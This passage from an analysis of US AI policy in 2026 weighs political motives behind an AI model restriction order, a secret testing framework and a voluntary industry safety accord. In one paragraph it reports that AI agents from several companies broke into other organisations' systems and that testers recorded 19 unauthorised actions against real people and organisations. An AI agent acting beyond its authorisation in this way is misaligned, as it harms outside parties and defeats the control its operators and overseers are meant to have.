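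**The quarrel with Anthropic.** Kahn noted in May that officials watched Anthropic's plans for sharing Mythos more closely than OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, a model with nearly the same abilities. In June, officials sent Anthropic a formal directive but OpenAI only a request. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that good relations with the government mattered at least as much as safety standards. But Arab News reported in *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* that the dispute had been easing. Hostility to Anthropic also does not explain why officials restricted OpenAI, though they might have done so to look consistent. The quarrel probably made the response harsher, but there is less reason to think it was the main cause.

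**Rival factions.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first official to hear of Jassy's concern. He had raised the alarm about Mythos early and had helped to get the June order signed, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Sacks was less involved from day to day, and Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's technology advisers, was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Phone calls from executives led to opposite decisions three weeks apart, so it clearly mattered who reached the president and when. But Bessent's side still needed an argument, which Jassy's warning provided.

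There is no direct evidence that anyone was thinking about voters that afternoon. But after Jassy called, the government had a specific warning that it could act on. If an attack had followed, opponents could have cited that warning, which is the kind of evidence that hurts a leader most. Fear of blame and concern for security were both reasons to impose the restrictions, so the restrictions are not evidence for one motive over the other.

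The reasons for lifting the restrictions are also hard to separate. An official told Axios that agency heads gradually approved changes meant to address the problem with the safeguards. By then the restrictions were hurting business and irritating allies. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes left the United States no better prepared for a global crisis.

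The episode shows that a government committed to deregulation could impose a costly rule within hours. It also suggests that Sacks was right to worry about a licensing system, although he had expected a future administration to create it.

### The secret framework and the summer's incidents

On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies the testing framework that the June order had called for. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose makers keep control of the underlying files, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, neither of which it clearly defines. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

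Voters cannot credit a president for a document they are not allowed to read, so the secrecy is hard to explain if leaders act only for show. It more likely comes from the security agencies, which prefer to work in secret and may not want attackers to know what they test.

Secrecy can still help a leader avoid blame. If a reviewed model later caused a disaster, opponents would struggle to find out what the government had promised to check. It would also be hard to say who had failed, because several officials, rather than one agency, would share responsibility for the reviews. There is no evidence that anyone designed the framework to avoid blame.

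Critics with very different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, expected something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

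The decision to leave out open models is harder to explain on security grounds, since a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it openly. The framework could have invited American developers to submit their open models, even though some of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which would probably have ignored a voluntary American framework. Sincere support for open models and the interests of companies that build on them are both plausible reasons for leaving them out.

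By then the public could see that something was going wrong. In August, Meta became the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to report that its AI agents had broken into another organisation's systems. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it said these came from only a few connected behaviours.

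The administration did not respond to the summer's incidents with restrictions like those of June. Public alarm alone does not explain the difference, because voters heard about the incidents but could not have known about the flaw in Fable 5 before the government acted. Officials may have judged that accidents during tests were less dangerous than a flaw that a hostile state could use. They may also have learned in June how much trouble a shutdown causes.

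### The accord of 29 September

Trump at first dismissed the growing public concern about AI. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

The two positions can be reconciled, since a person can think AI will not destroy humanity and still worry about hackers. But Trump's opinion of the danger is unlikely to have changed much in two weeks, so political pressure explains the timing better than a change of belief does.

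Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. It should watch for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical threats, and prevent its models from hacking other systems.
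2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or organisation makes an independent assessment of the controls.
4. **A committee of the company's board.** It receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text leaves open the possibility of making the four steps law later.

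The idea for the pledge came from Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg later circulated a draft, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the pledge, but neither company signed.

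The accord sets no deadline for compliance and no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. The article also says that companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. The government could still threaten a company with export controls, as it had in June, but that power comes from existing law, not the accord.

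The evidence for fear of blame is strongest in this case. Rugaber and colleagues say the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and it took place five weeks before the election. After lunch Trump led the executives out to the White House driveway and answered questions for about half an hour. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, says he rarely speaks to journalists there. Asked whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans in November, he said technology companies would work to make communities "happy" about the construction. He later told reporters that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". He also called the accord "a form of protection".

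Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). He combined credit claiming with blame avoidance by crediting the president with the agreement and making the companies responsible for what happened next. Amodei, by contrast, called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that the technology had "very real risks".

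Industry pressure explains the content of the agreement that Trump signed in September better than fear of blame does. Zuckerberg helped stop a voluntary testing order in May and then wrote the first draft of the agreement. Trump wanted something to show the public, and executives who were also donors had a large say in what the agreement would require of them.

There is less evidence that security warnings shaped the accord. Earlier that day Trump had said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and officials who thought an attack was close would probably have asked for deadlines. Still, if the companies keep their promises, the accord could reduce some risks that the June order did not reach. It covers biological and chemical risks, while the order's tests concerned hacking. It also covers models during training. The order offered the government access only before release, so it would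 have done little about accidents inside a company.

The event was also a political risk for Trump. He appeared on camera with the heads of the companies most likely to be involved in an AI disaster and signed the same document they did. A president who cared only about avoiding blame might have kept more distance, but Trump seems to have wanted the credit and the companies' support enough to accept the risk.

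### After the accord

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Choosing an intelligence chief fits a concern about security, but announcing a task force with a memorable name a month before an election is also an easy way to look active. The task force's work will be better evidence of Trump's motives than its launch, especially if it recommends something that companies dislike.

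In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The two statements are consistent if he wants guardrails that companies accept voluntarily. They would also suit an undecided politician, who could later quote the first to worried voters and the second to donors.

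In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. They did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. A private request like this earns a president no credit with voters. Like the June restrictions, it suggests that security agencies can get the government to act without public pressure.

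### What separates the explanations

A comparison of the four main measures helps to separate the motives better than any one of them does.

| Measure | What came before it | Could a company refuse? | Could voters see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Mythos and weeks of argument among advisers | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions of 12 June | A private warning from Amazon | No, in Anthropic's case | Yes, once the models went offline |
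| August framework | The June order | Yes | Only through leaks |
| Accord of 29 September | Publicised incidents, worried voters and a coming election | Yes | Yes, at a White House event |

The only compulsory measure followed a private warning, while the measure that followed the most public pressure was voluntary and was presented by Trump on camera. This pattern fits the prediction that leaders choose easy, visible protection in ordinary times and tighten the rules when a disaster seems close. But it also fits the simpler explanation that officials responded to a security threat in June and a public-relations problem in September.

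To tell these accounts apart, researchers would need to see how the administration responds to a danger for which the president could not be blamed, such as one that threatened only other countries or would arise years after he left office. If the administration made sacrifices to prevent such a danger, it must have had a motive other than avoiding blame. The June restrictions give a small clue, because they protected Americans partly by cutting off foreign users, including people who defend allied countries' computer systems. A government worried about harm everywhere might have tried to keep those defenders' access, although officials who suspected Chinese access may have seen no quick way to do so.

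Internal records could help too. A memo about voters' reactions to a cyberattack would support the Times' account, and one about only the risk to power stations would weaken it. For now, most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from unnamed officials and executives, who have reasons to influence how people see them and their colleagues.

Sincere belief explains the direction of policy better than its timing. Trump gave America's lead over China as a reason for restraint in both May and September, and on 29 September he said the race would have no "second place". He seems to mean it, but a constant belief cannot explain why he cancelled an order in May and signed almost the same one in June.

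Biden's record suggests that beliefs still matter. In July 2023 he announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and three months later he signed the order that Trump would revoke. No visible AI disaster had happened, and the companies had similar interests to those they had under Trump. The two presidents led the same political system but chose different levels of protection. They had different supporters as well as different beliefs, so the comparison doesn't show how much each mattered, but electoral incentives clearly leave a president some choice. Axios pointed out that by May 2026 Trump's officials were considering several ideas from the order he had revoked, so a new threat can bring leaders with different beliefs closer together.

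### A president who cannot run again

The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so an AI disaster cannot cost him re-election. If re-election were the only motive for avoiding blame, he would have had no reason to sign the accord. Concern for his party, his legacy or about an opposition Congress could also motivate him to avoid blame, though not in quite the same way.

Before the November midterms, Trump had a personal reason to care about Republican votes, because losing Congress would expose him to investigations and block his plans. That reason has now gone, and the next national election will choose his successor. He may care less about a successor's votes than he would about his own. In the earlier example, a safety rule saved a leader an average of 0.45 points by preventing blame and lost him 0.30 points by annoying donors. A president who gave the saved votes half their weight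 would count them as about 0.23 points. If he still felt the full loss from annoying donors, he would reject the rule.

The people around Trump have longer careers ahead. Vance could run for president in 2028 and would have to defend the administration's record. Opponents of the May order tried to get Vance's staff to raise concerns about it with Trump, so they evidently thought Vance's office had influence. The Times' report also described what "administration officials" wanted. Even if Trump doesn't fear voters himself, he may follow the advice of people who do, although a new adviser or a persuasive phone call can quickly change that.

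Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. This gives Trump a strong reason to promote AI. His statements about the industrial revolution and "unbelievable growth" suggest that he expects people to remember AI as a historic achievement.

In principle, concern for his legacy could also make a president more careful than the prospect of re-election would. Voters can punish him little more for a million deaths than for a thousand, but historians would judge those disasters very differently. Historians would also notice if a decision he made in 2026 led to a disaster in 2030, when voters could no longer punish him. But concern for his legacy would make him more careful only if he thinks such a disaster is likely. If he believes the main danger is losing to China, the same concern would lead him to take more risks.

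Democrats, the opposition party, will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Their committees will be able to demand documents and question officials in public, including about the secret framework and what the government knew before it lifted the June restrictions. If a disaster happened, voters would be more likely to learn about any warnings that officials had ignored. Officials who expect this could take warnings more seriously or put fewer of them in writing.

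Congress would find it much harder to punish the president directly. The House can impeach him by a simple majority, but removing him requires 67 votes in the Senate, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join the 56 Democrats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats could attach AI rules to spending bills that Trump wants to sign, but he could refuse to sign those too.

It is too early to tell how far these motives replace re-election. Trump's remark against "robust regulation" 16 days after the midterms is weak evidence that the election had been holding him back, because he had said similar things before the vote and was speaking to foreign leaders, some of whom might want to regulate American companies. A better test will be whether he accepts a costly safety measure in 2027, when no election is near.

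Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI models. If Congress passed such a bill, Trump would have to choose whether to veto it, and a veto would make him easier to blame for a later disaster. If Democrats controlled Congress and failed to pass one, he could tell voters that they had done nothing.
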